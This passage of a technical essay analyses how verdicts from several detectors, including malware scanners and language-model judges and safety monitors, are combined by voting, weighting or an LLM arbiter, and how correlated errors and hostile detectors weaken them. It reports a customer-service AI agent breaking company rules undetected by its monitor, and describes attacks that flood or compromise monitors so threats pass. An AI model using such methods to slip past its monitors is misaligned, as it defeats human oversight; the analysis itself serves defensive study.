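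None of these thresholds stayed reliable, because the group of scanners kept changing. Salem tested them every few weeks against 100 hand-checked apps from 2019, ten of which were malicious. On 27 September 2019, the four-alarm threshold caught eight of the ten. Six weeks later it caught six. One of the two newly missed apps had dropped from six alarms to one because VirusTotal had omitted four of the scanners from its new report and a fifth had changed its verdict. With only ten malicious apps, the size of the decline is uncertain, but the reports made its cause clear.

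Some scanners on VirusTotal were also running the wrong software. BitDefender used an edition built for Windows, which detected none of the malicious apps in either of Salem's two hand-checked sets. The version it offered to phone users caught more than half of those in the older set. Vendors choose which version VirusTotal runs, so a scanner's general reputation was a poor guide to how reliable its vote was there.

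A threat's age also matters. The malicious apps in Salem's older set typically drew 15 to 20 alarms, while those from 2019 drew about seven, since fewer vendors had learned to recognise them. A fixed threshold is therefore more likely to miss new threats, which are the ones a defender most needs to catch. *Maat* proposed using labelled apps to learn which scanners to rely on, a form of weighted trust, but fixed counts have remained in use. Bragança, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), who introduce a collection of 1.34 million Android apps in *MH-1M*, write that one or two alarms may be a false positive, while a file with eight or more generally counts as malicious.

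Losing a detector can change the voting rule even more in a small group than in a large one. If one of the company's three detectors stops responding and the software counts the missing verdict as "no alarm", the 2-of-3 rule now requires both remaining detectors to raise an alarm. The company would then miss 19 threats a day instead of about three.

### Shared errors and effective votes

The formula assumes that detectors make errors independently, even when the group is stable and the threshold is sensible. Detectors may share errors because they were trained on the same data, because some items are hard for every method, or because they all receive the same corrupted input. Shared errors reduce how much information each additional vote adds.

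The usual measure of this loss comes from survey sampling. If a pollster interviews ten neighbours who tend to think alike, the answers contain less information than ten answers from across the country. For votes with a mean pairwise correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The number of independent votes with the same variance is therefore:

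effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In this formula, k is the number of detectors, not the alarm threshold. Every vote counts in full when r is 0, and the whole group counts as one vote when r is 1. For values of r in between, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, however many detectors the group contains.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 effective votes.

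The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, allowing for some pairs being harder than others, and the majority of that panel was right about 94% of the time. The best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost nothing. On two other sets of sentence problems, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Finding the best model requires labelled examples, so a user without them might reasonably prefer the panel to a model picked at random.

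All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Similarly, an item that every detector in a security system passes deserves less confidence than the number of detectors suggests.

Ambiguity in the pairs explains little of the gap between 72% and 94%. If a hundred people disagree about an answer, nine models that all depart from the most common one may not share a defect. But shared difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main analysis and 13.5% with a finer measure. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

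Using models from different developers did not help much. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting their votes by accuracy barely improved the result.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found weaker but still substantial overlap among ten judges asked to pick the better of two answers. The judges were five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt. Over 1,133 pairs of answers, the mean correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes.

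Stronger models shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together had only 1.41 effective votes. The correlation between their errors and those of the small models was much lower, about 0.07. A mixed group of eleven models had 3.83 effective votes, the most of any group in that comparison.

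The mixed group's majority was nevertheless less accurate than that of the three top models. It was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3%. The weaker judges' votes were more independent but also more often wrong. On a second set of pairs, where the top models were less accurate, the mixed group's majority did better, with 71.3% correct compared with 68.0%. Effective votes therefore measure how much the errors overlap and can't predict how accurate a majority will be, as Hossain and colleagues point out.

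Both studies tested judges on evaluation tasks, not threat detection. The judges were all language models reading the same text, so their errors are probably more alike than those of a language model and a signature scanner. On the other hand, none of the items came from an attacker trying to fool every judge at once. The correlations in these studies show how much shared errors can matter, but a security team would have to measure the correlations among its own systems.

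### The three-detector example with shared errors

Suppose that the company's detectors share errors to about the same extent as Kohli's judges. A simple way to model this is to assume that, on each event, the three detectors act as one with probability 0.39 and independently otherwise. When they act as one, they all give the same verdict, with the error rates of a single detector. This makes the correlation between any two of them 0.39, both for misses and for false alarms. The group's error rates become:

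group rate = 0.39 × single detector's rate + 0.61 × independent group's rate

For the any-alarm rule, the missed-threat rate is 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 0.1%, or about 4.0%. Out of 100 hostile and 999,900 harmless events a day, the three rules now give:

| | Threats missed, independent | Threats missed, shared errors | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 0.1 | 4.0 | 29,698 | about 22,000 |
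| 2-of-3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 298 | about 4,080 |
| Unanimity | 27 | 20 | 1 | about 3,900 |

Shared errors hurt each rule most where it was strongest. The any-alarm rule misses forty times as many threats as it would with independent detectors, and unanimity raises thousands of false alarms instead of one. Shared errors also make the two rules' weaknesses slightly milder. The any-alarm rule's false alarms fall to about 22,000 because several detectors often flag the same harmless event, which counts as only one false alarm.

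The 2-of-3 rule still misses fewer threats and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector, but the improvement is much smaller than the formula for independent detectors predicted. The rule misses twice as many threats as predicted and raises nearly fourteen times as many false alarms. Unanimity loses almost all its advantage, since requiring the third detector to agree removes about 180 false alarms a day but misses 15 more threats. In this model, the any-alarm rule misses at least 3.9 threats a day no matter how many detectors of the same kind are added, because they all fail together on those threats.

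Groups with the same average correlation can miss different numbers of threats, depending on how the correlation is spread across the pairs of detectors. Suppose instead that two of the detectors are identical and the third is fully independent. The three pairwise correlations are then 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.33. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the identical pair always decides the verdict, so the group misses 10 threats a day, just as one detector would. If the same average correlation were spread evenly, as in the first model, the group would miss 5.2. Under the any-alarm rule, the group misses fewer threats with the identical pair than with the even spread, 1 a day compared with 3.4, because the third detector can still raise the alarm when the pair misses a threat.

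Hossain and colleagues observed this kind of effect in their experiments. When they concentrated errors in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. A company that relies on majority vote therefore needs to check for clusters of similar detectors as well as the average correlation.

### Mixed and uniform groups

Dissimilar models should break up such clusters. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having small language models judge whether the answers of five other models to 5,000 prompts were harmful. The mixed groups were all 20 possible combinations of three different models from a pool of six. The uniform group was three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1, which could disagree because the software picks some words at random. Both kinds of group used the 2-of-3 rule.

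The figures for the mixed groups are medians over the 20 combinations:

| Model that wrote the answers | Mixed: missed | Mixed: false alarms | Uniform: missed | Uniform: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4% | 3.5% | 50.4% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% | 4.7% | 48.6% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78.4% | 2.9% | 69.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 10.8% | 62.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% | 12.9% | 63.4% | 4.8% |

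The typical mixed group did not do better on both measures for any model's answers. For the first three models it raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful answers, and for the two Qwen models it did the reverse. Chen and colleagues emphasise that precision, the share of alarms that were right, improved on the two GLM models. But a single detector can often make the same trade between false alarms and missed harmful answers by moving its threshold, so these results are weak evidence that diversity itself helps.

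The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of mixing models, because the mixed groups contained models that were individually stricter or more lenient than Llama, and that alone would shift both error rates. A fairer test would compare each mixed group with uniform groups built from each of its members. The correct labels came from another model, Qwen3-235B, and a model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, served as a judge in half of the combinations. A second model agreed with 99 of 100 labels in a check, but Qwen3-235B had labeled only nine of those answers harmful, so the check gives little evidence about how accurate the labels are for harmful answers.

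The number of votes was more clearly useful as a measure of risk. On average, answers with more votes against them were more likely to be harmful, and the likelihood rose most sharply between one vote and two. That supports reading the most-flagged answers first, even when it is unclear whether two votes should block an answer.

### Why low overlap does not prove useful diversity

Detectors with correlated errors can still raise alarms on mostly different items. Two detectors can disagree because each detects threats that the other misses, or because each raises its own false alarms. Counting alarms can't distinguish these cases, so the small overlap between the ClawHub scanners may be less promising than it looked.

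When threats are rare, most alarms are false, so someone who saw only the alarms would have little chance of noticing whether the detectors miss the same threats. Consider two versions of the company's three detectors, both with independent false alarms. If their misses are also independent, all three flag about 0.2% of the events that at least one flags, and together they miss one threat every ten days. If they have identical blind spots, the overlap is about 0.3%, but together they miss ten threats a day, a hundred times as many.

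To tell the two apart, the company needs a set of known threats, including some that none of its detectors flagged. It can check how often the second detector catches threats that the first one missed. If the second detector catches 90% of threats overall but only 20% of those the first one missed, the detectors tend to miss the same threats.

*After the Party* provides enough data for a rough version of this check. If the three ClawHub scanners had missed listings independently, all three would have missed about 23% of those that deserved a flag. All three actually missed about 35%. That estimate is based on a sample of 100 unflagged listings, of which about a quarter deserved a flag, so chance could explain part of the difference.

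The other two scanners also added little to the language model, which caught about 65 of the roughly 107 listings in the pool that deserved a flag. VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged 25 listings that the language model had passed, but only four or five of these deserved it. That rate, around 18%, is no better than the 24% among listings that no scanner had flagged. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that flags from the other two scanners helped find the threats the language model had missed.

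## Weighted trust and the model as arbiter

A vote count gives a weak detector's verdict the same weight as a strong one's. Weighted trust corrects this by counting some detectors' verdicts more than others'. If the detectors err independently, an exact formula gives the best weights.

### The best weights for independent detectors

The formula comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose the detectors return some pattern of verdicts on an event, such as an alarm from the first and silence from the rest. Stopping the event is cheaper on average than letting it through if:

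b × P(pattern | threat) × cost of a miss > (1 − b) × P(pattern | harmless) × cost of a false alarm

Here b is the base rate, and P(pattern | threat) is the share of threats that produce this pattern. Dividing both sides puts everything about the detectors on the left:

P(pattern | threat) / P(pattern | harmless) > ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The fraction on the left is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more common the pattern is among threats than among harmless events. For independent detectors it is a product with one factor for each detector, (1 − m)/f for an alarm and m/(1 − f) for silence. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

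- an alarm adds ln((1 − m)/f)
- silence adds ln(m/(1 − f)), which is negative for any useful detector
- the defenders act if the total exceeds ln((1 − b)/b) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived this rule for surveillance sensors that each send a yes-or-no decision to a central computer. In economics, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, reached a similar result for committees whose members share a goal but differ in ability. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* summarises the result as giving each vote a weight proportional to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, if the two options are symmetric. Someone who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Two colleagues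 who are each right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, so the first person should overrule them when they both disagree.

When all the detectors have the same error rates, their weights are equal and the rule reduces to counting alarms. The formula then gives the number of alarms to require. For the company's three original detectors, with m = 10%, f = 1% and one threat in 10,000 events, unanimity is the best of the three counting rules if a missed threat is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Majority vote is best if it is between 12 and about 10,900 times as bad, and the any-alarm rule is best above that.

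### One strong detector and two weak ones

Now suppose the company replaces its detectors with three unequal ones. Detector A misses 5% of threats and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless events. B and C each miss 30% and raise false alarms on 5%. An alarm from A adds 6.856 and its silence subtracts 2.995. An alarm from B or C adds 2.639 and silence subtracts 1.153. With 100 threats and 999,900 harmless events a day, the possible patterns are:

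| Detectors that raise an alarm | Score | Threats per day | Harmless events per day | Share that are threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12.13 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 95% |
| A and one of the others | 8.34 | 39.9 | 95 | 30% |
| A alone | 4.55 | 8.6 | 902 | 0.9% |
| B and C | 2.28 | 2.5 | 2,497 | 0.1% |
| B or C alone | −1.51 | 2.1 | 94,895 | 0.002% |
| None | −5.30 | 0.5 | 901,507 | 0.00005% |

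A is a good detector and B and C are weak, so an alarm from A alone scores higher than alarms from both B and C. The 2-of-3 rule reverses that order, because it ignores an alarm from A alone but acts when B and C agree. It would miss 11 threats a day and raise about 2,600 false alarms. Acting on every alarm from A and ignoring B and C would miss five threats a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

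Yet when A alone raises an alarm, the threat is real less than 1% of the time. If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally harmful, the base rate alone sets the threshold at 9.21, and only a unanimous alarm reaches it. Acting on A's lone alarm makes sense if a missed threat is more than about 106 times as harmful as a false alarm. For an alarm from B and C without A, that ratio must exceed about 1,020. B and C are most useful for deciding which of A's alarms to believe, since a supporting alarm from either raises the chance of a real threat from 0.9% to 30%.

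### Ranking every pattern of verdicts

Defenders often can't estimate the harm from a missed threat, but they know how many false alarms they can handle. They can then rank the patterns of verdicts by likelihood ratio and act on them from the top down until they reach that limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same verdicts catches more threats for that number of false alarms.

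If the company can tolerate 500 false alarms a day, it should act on all the alarms in the first two rows of the table, which include about 97 false ones. It should also act on a random 45% of the alarms that only A raises. It would then catch about 90 threats a day.

Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, applied the lemma to groups of detectors. An ROC curve plots the share of threats caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Ranking the patterns of verdicts by likelihood ratio produces the highest curve any combination rule can achieve. Three detectors can produce eight patterns, which gives 256 ways to choose which ones trigger action. The ranking narrows the search to at most nine, including the two trivial rules of always acting and never acting.

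Multiplying one factor per detector requires independence, but the lemma itself doesn't. If the company knows how often each complete pattern occurs among threats and among harmless events, the ranking already accounts for shared errors. Suppose that C is an exact copy of B. Alarms from both then contain no more information than an alarm from one. If A raises no alarm, this pattern scores −0.36, which means it is slightly more common among harmless events. The formula for independent detectors counts the same evidence twice and gives 2.28, which wrongly indicates a threat.

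Shared errors can even make an alarm count as evidence against a threat. In an example by Barreno and colleagues, one detector flags 70% of threats and 20% of harmless items, and another flags 42.5% of threats and 40% of harmless items. An alarm from the first alone is 3.75 times as common among threats as among harmless items, but an alarm from both is only 3.25 times as common. When the first detector raises an alarm, defenders should therefore be slightly more suspicious if the second does not. A weighted vote cannot reproduce this if every detector has a positive weight.

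The frequencies are hard to obtain. With n detectors there are 2ⁿ patterns, so ten detectors produce 1,024 and the seventy or so engines on VirusTotal could produce about 10²¹. A company would need examples of both threats and harmless events for each pattern it wanted to rank directly. Even with only A, B and C, a threat that triggers no alarm turns up less than once every two days, and the detectors can't help find it. Barreno and colleagues estimated the frequencies by counting patterns in training data, where some patterns may never appear.

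Working with correlations has the same problem. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's formula to shared errors, but it requires the correlations among every pair of detectors, every group of three, and so on. Ten detectors have 1,013 such correlations for threats and another 1,013 for harmless events. Most practical systems therefore simplify, most commonly by treating detectors as independent.

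### Weights from labelled tests

Even if the detectors are independent, someone has to estimate m and f for each one. The most direct way is to run the detectors on items whose true status is known and count the errors.

A small test can give a misleading weight. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 1,000 harmless items. The formula would then give its alarm an infinite weight, and that alarm would override every other detector. The company would need a larger test or a rule that assumes at least a few errors.

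Weights also go out of date when threats change. Suppose attackers adopt a technique that raises A's miss rate from 5% to 60%. A's silence should now subtract only about 0.5 from the score, but the old weight still subtracts 3. An alarm from B and C without A should score 4.77, which is higher than the 4.55 that A's lone alarm scored before the change. With the old weights it scores only 2.28, so the company still ranks it below A's lone alarm, although it is now the stronger sign of a threat.

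A test also measures only the failures that its labels cover. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs in which an AI agent handled customer-service problems for a telephone company. A benchmark had labelled 231 of the runs as failures based on their outcomes, and a monitor trained on those labels caught 161 of them. But it caught none of the 30 runs in which the agent broke the company's rules by restoring a phone line after its contract had ended. The benchmark had scored 22 of these runs as successes. When Huang trained the same kind of monitor on labels for that one rule, it caught 22 of the 30, although 42 of its 64 alarms were false. Weighting the first monitor by its performance on the outcome labels would have made its lack of alarms look like evidence that the agent had followed this rule, even though the monitor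 could not detect breaches of it.

An update can suddenly make a detector's weight wrong. The antivirus engine that stopped recognising 586 samples would have kept its old weight until the next test. Tests also can't expose a detector that performs well on test items and gives false verdicts only on a few chosen real events. Its good test results would give it more influence over those events.

### Estimating weights without labels

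Labels are expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to infer reliability from the verdicts alone. The best-known method, published by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene in 1979, treats each item's true status as an unknown to be estimated along with the error rates:

1. Give each event a provisional probability of being a threat, for example 1 if most detectors flagged it and 0 otherwise.
2. Use these probabilities as labels to estimate the base rate and each detector's m and f. An event with a probability of 0.3 counts as three-tenths of a threat and seven-tenths of a harmless event.
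3. Put the estimated rates into the weighted formula and recalculate each event's probability.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

A detector that agrees with the provisional labels gains weight, and the labels then move towards its verdicts. When threats are rare, most of the initial threat labels can be wrong. On an average day, at least two of A, B and C flag about 2,684 events, of which only 89 are threats. Most of these supposed threats are harmless events that B and C happened to flag together. Measured against those labels, B and C each seem to catch about 97% of threats, while A, the best detector, seems to catch 7%.

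Later rounds can correct this if the detectors err independently and there is enough data. Three detectors are the minimum. The shares of the eight verdict patterns add up to 100%, which leaves seven free numbers. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each detector), with none left to check the assumption of independence. If B and C share errors, their agreement may lead the method to overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight.

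The same weakness appears when threats change. If only A detects a new attack, the method may count A's lone alarms as false and reduce its weight. If a developer updates one of the models, pooling its old and new verdicts gives an average that describes neither version. A detector that agrees with the others on ordinary events can also keep a high weight while giving misleading verdicts on the few events an attacker cares about.

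### Running reputation scores

A reputation score updates a detector's weight after each verdict. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes doing this without labels. The method compares each detector's verdict with the combined decision of all the others, keeps only the comparisons in which that decision seems reliable, and estimates the detector's error rates by counting. A later version, *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources*, covers cases where threats and harmless events are not equally common.

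Judging A by the verdicts of B and C is hard when threats are very rare. B and C both raise an alarm on about 2,550 events a day, only 49 of which are threats. If their agreement is enough to label an event a threat, A appears to miss 98% of threats. If the rule takes the base rate into account, B and C alone never provide enough evidence, so no event counts as a threat on which to judge A.

Using confirmed incidents instead of the other detectors' verdicts avoids this problem, but the score still reacts slowly. Suppose A has caught 950 of 1,000 confirmed threats and then, after an update or a change in attackers' methods, starts missing every one. After 50 more threats, its overall miss rate has risen only from 5% to 9.5%, and its silence still subtracts about 2.35. A score based on only the latest 100 threats would reflect a miss rate of more than 50%. But with so few threats, that rate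 can swing by several percentage points even when nothing has changed.

A detector can also earn trust on easy cases and then use it to mislead on one that matters. If its trust score covers a long history, a single bad verdict hardly changes the score. If the score covers only recent verdicts, the detector can recover its reputation quickly. Limiting how much any one detector can add to or subtract from the total reduces the damage in both cases, but it also gives an excellent detector less influence than it would have under the formula.

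### Tests of weighted panels

Kohli compared several weighting methods on the nine language-model judges described earlier. The figures below show the percentage of correct answers on three sets of sentence problems (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI) and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
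| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Independent judges (simulated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. Dawid–Skene, which did not use the correct answers, did worse than the majority vote on MNLI. Setting the weights from correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 percentage points on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considered it unstable.

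The comparison is a hard test for accuracy weighting because the judges' error rates on MNLI ranged only from 28% to 36%, so even the ideal weights would have been close to equal. Weighting can help more when detectors differ as much as A and B do. It still can't recover information that none of the detectors provides, and Kohli's panel had only about two effective votes.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) reports a test by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, using 929 prompts. Of these, 770 were harmless prompts selected from the traffic of public-service chatbots, including commands that could easily pass for attacks. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o wrote and refined by trying them on the chatbots.

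Five language models judged each prompt and stated how confident they were. Le and colleagues converted the answers into scores from 0 (certainly safe) to 1 (certainly an attack) and took a weighted average. They searched for the weights and threshold that gave the best F1 on four-fifths of the prompts, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every prompt had been tested once. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

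| Group | Best F1 | Groups that beat their strongest part |
|---|---|---|
| One model (GPT-5.1) | 0.8800 | – |
| Two models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini) | 0.8964 | 4 of 10 |
| Three models (the same two and Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.9014 | 2 of 10 |
| Four models (the same three and Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.8988 | 0 of 5 |

The strongest part of a pair is its better member, and the strongest part of a larger group is the best smaller group inside it. The best mixture improved on GPT-5.1 by 0.0214, which is probably only six or seven fewer wrong verdicts out of 929. Even that may overstate the gain, because this mixture was the best of 25 that Le and colleagues tried.

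Le and colleagues blame the losses in larger groups on conflicting signals. Overfitting is another likely cause. A mixture can copy its best member by giving the others almost no weight, so well-chosen weights shouldn't do much worse than that member. But each search used only about 127 attacks to choose the weights, and weights that suited those attacks may not have suited the rest. Adding a model increases this risk because there is another weight to fit.

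The results also depend on how common attacks are. About 17% of the test prompts were attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, GPT-5.1's precision at the standard threshold would fall from 98% to about 2%, and weights and a threshold chosen for the test set would produce far too many false alarms.

### A language model as arbiter

An arbiter can read the reasons for each verdict and consider what the item is supposed to do, whereas a weighted vote uses only the verdicts. On ClawHub, the registry of agent skills, the arbiter receives the three scanners' results, the skill's origin and its moderation history. For 99.6% of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset, the arbiter was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which labeled 87.1% of its verdicts high confidence.

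The scanners agreed on very few of the skills they flagged. VirusTotal and the static analyser both flagged 586 skills, or 6.5% of the skills flagged by either one. The overlap was 9.4% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 10.4% for SkillSpector and the static analyser. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry, while each of the others flagged less than 8%.

The arbiter's verdicts show that each scanner contributed to a different kind of decision:

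| Arbiter's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analyser | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector often flags skills that ask for too much access or don't explain what they do, and the registry usually calls these suspicious. The registry more often bases malicious verdicts on malware in the bundled files, which VirusTotal looks for. An alarm from SkillSpector makes a suspicious verdict more likely but a malicious one less likely, so no single weight for it could work for both verdicts.

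The arbiter often overruled the scanners in both directions. It cleared 15,273 of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner had flagged, and it judged 5,383 unflagged skills suspicious or malicious. One cleared skill, which had the maximum SkillSpector risk score of 100, copied meeting notes to the user's computer using an existing login, and this behavior was disclosed. The arbiter judged a different skill malicious because it promoted ways to get past the tests websites use to block bots. Koc and colleagues compare this skill to hacking tools, which a registry may refuse to distribute even if they don't harm the person who installs them.

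A vote would have trouble making these distinctions, as the Dawid–Skene method illustrates. The method uses how often each pattern of alarms occurs in the ClawHub data to divide the skills into two groups, and it puts about 38% of them in the riskier one. The arbiter judged almost exactly the same share suspicious or malicious, though the 38% estimate could easily be off by several points. The method's estimates of the scanners' error rates are also fairly close to those implied by the arbiter's verdicts. This agreement is weak support for the arbiter because the arbiter had read the same scanner results.

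Dawid–Skene also gives malware little weight. It gives a skill flagged only by VirusTotal a 31% chance of belonging to the riskier group, less than the 38% for an average skill. Yet VirusTotal was the only scanner to flag at least 110 of the 206 skills the arbiter judged malicious. The method divides skills into just two groups in the way that best explains the scanners' overlaps, and here that division mostly reflects broad permissions and poor disclosure.

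The arbiter's flexibility makes its errors harder to measure than those of a formula. Its weights are implicit and can vary from one skill to the next, and Koc and colleagues warn that a different model could set a different boundary between clean and suspicious. Unlike a fixed formula, the arbiter also reads text written by the person whose skill it is judging.

Without human labels, the released data can't show how often the arbiter is right. SkillSpector is itself partly based on a language model, so it may agree with the arbiter because the two judge in similar ways, rather than because of independent evidence. People had confirmed some skills as malicious, but Koc and colleagues left those labels out of the first release. They suggest that a later version could include human judgements, especially on skills where the scanners disagreed.

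## How the rules hold up when the attacker knows them

So far, the detectors have erred only by accident. An attacker who knows the combination rule can pick the detector whose verdict matters most and either take it over or deceive it. The table shows what the attacker gains from one such detector if all the others judge correctly:

| Rule | If it raises false alarms | If it stays silent about threats |
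|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | It can block everything | It can hide nothing |
| Unanimity | It can block nothing | It can hide everything |
| Majority vote (three or more detectors) | It can block nothing | It can hide nothing |
| Weighted trust | It can block an item if its own weight reaches the threshold | It can hide a threat if the others can't reach the threshold without it |

Under a k-of-n rule, k hostile detectors can raise an alarm on anything. By staying silent, n − k + 1 hostile detectors can keep anything from raising an alarm, because fewer than k detectors remain. To prevent h hostile detectors from doing either, h must be less than k and no more than n − k. This is possible only if n is at least 2h + 1, and majority vote then meets both conditions. Three detectors can tolerate one hostile member, and five can tolerate two.

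This guarantee is weaker when the honest detectors also make mistakes. In the company's original example, with three independent detectors that each miss 10% of threats and wrongly flag 1% of harmless events, one hostile member changes the daily figures as follows:

| Rule | Threats missed, all honest | Threats missed, one always silent | False alarms, all honest | False alarms, one always alarming |
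|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 29,698 | 999,900 |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8 | 19 | 298 | 19,898 |
| Unanimity | 27 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

A clever hostile detector would flag everything except threats. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the company would then miss 19 threats and raise 19,898 false alarms a day, about twice as many of each as with one honest detector alone.

Under weighted trust, the damage depends on which detector turns hostile. The company with one strong detector, A, and two weak ones, B and C, catches about 90 threats a day if it accepts 500 false alarms. If B never flags threats, the company still catches about 79. If A never flags them, the company catches none, because alarms from B and C can't reach the threshold without A. False alarms double to about 1,000 a day if B flags everything, and rise to about 500,000 if A does. An attacker who knows the weights, which are the best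 ones for honest detectors, can therefore see that A is the most damaging detector to compromise.

A detector also shouldn't be able to set its own weight. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises a method that favours the language models reporting the most confidence, because the method assumes that hostile models will report their confidence honestly. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" member is one that may behave in any way, including lying.

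No choice of weights helps once half the members are hostile and nobody can tell which half. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves this for sensors that are otherwise alike. If half of them report the opposite of what they observe, an average of half the sensors raise an alarm whether an item is a threat or harmless, so the reports contain no information.

These limits are also hard to apply if nobody knows how many members are hostile. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known number, but that in a network of AI agents the number can grow as one compromised agent affects others.

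### False alarms as a weapon

A burglar who can't get past an alarm can set it off night after night until the guards stop believing it. According to *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, an attacker can defeat an alarm just by persuading the guards that it has become unreliable.

The same attack works on a queue of alarms. Suppose the company uses the 2-of-3 rule and has the 20 reviewers from the earlier example, who together can read 4,800 alarms a day and overlook 10% of the threats they read. They normally receive about 395 alarms a day, read them all and stop about 87 threats. If a hostile detector starts raising an alarm on everything, the queue grows to about 20,000 alarms a day. If unread items go through, the reviewers then stop only about 21 threats, although the group flags slightly more threats than before.

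*RADAMS* (2021) calls this an informational denial-of-service attack, because it exhausts people's attention. The attacker can do it without controlling a detector, by sending large numbers of harmless items that look like threats. Each item has to trigger only the most easily triggered detector under the any-alarm rule, but two detectors under the 2-of-3 rule.

Overload can also lead people to weaken the detectors. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes analysts who cope with a flood of poor alarms by suppressing whole categories of them, which creates blind spots where a skilled attacker can send a real threat. Software can also miss threats if an overloaded detector runs out of time and the system lets unchecked actions through, as *From Shield to Target* (2026) warns.

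Sometimes the attacker wants to cause a false alarm. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a language model's safety filter reject a legitimate user's requests. *Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Duan, Min and colleagues, 2011) analyses a similar attack on unlicensed radios, which may use a channel only while its licensed owner is not transmitting. The radios pool their observations, and under the any-alarm rule one report of a signal keeps them all off the channel. Hostile radios can report a signal that isn't there and then use the channel themselves. The paper shows that without countermeasures the honest radios never get to transmit.

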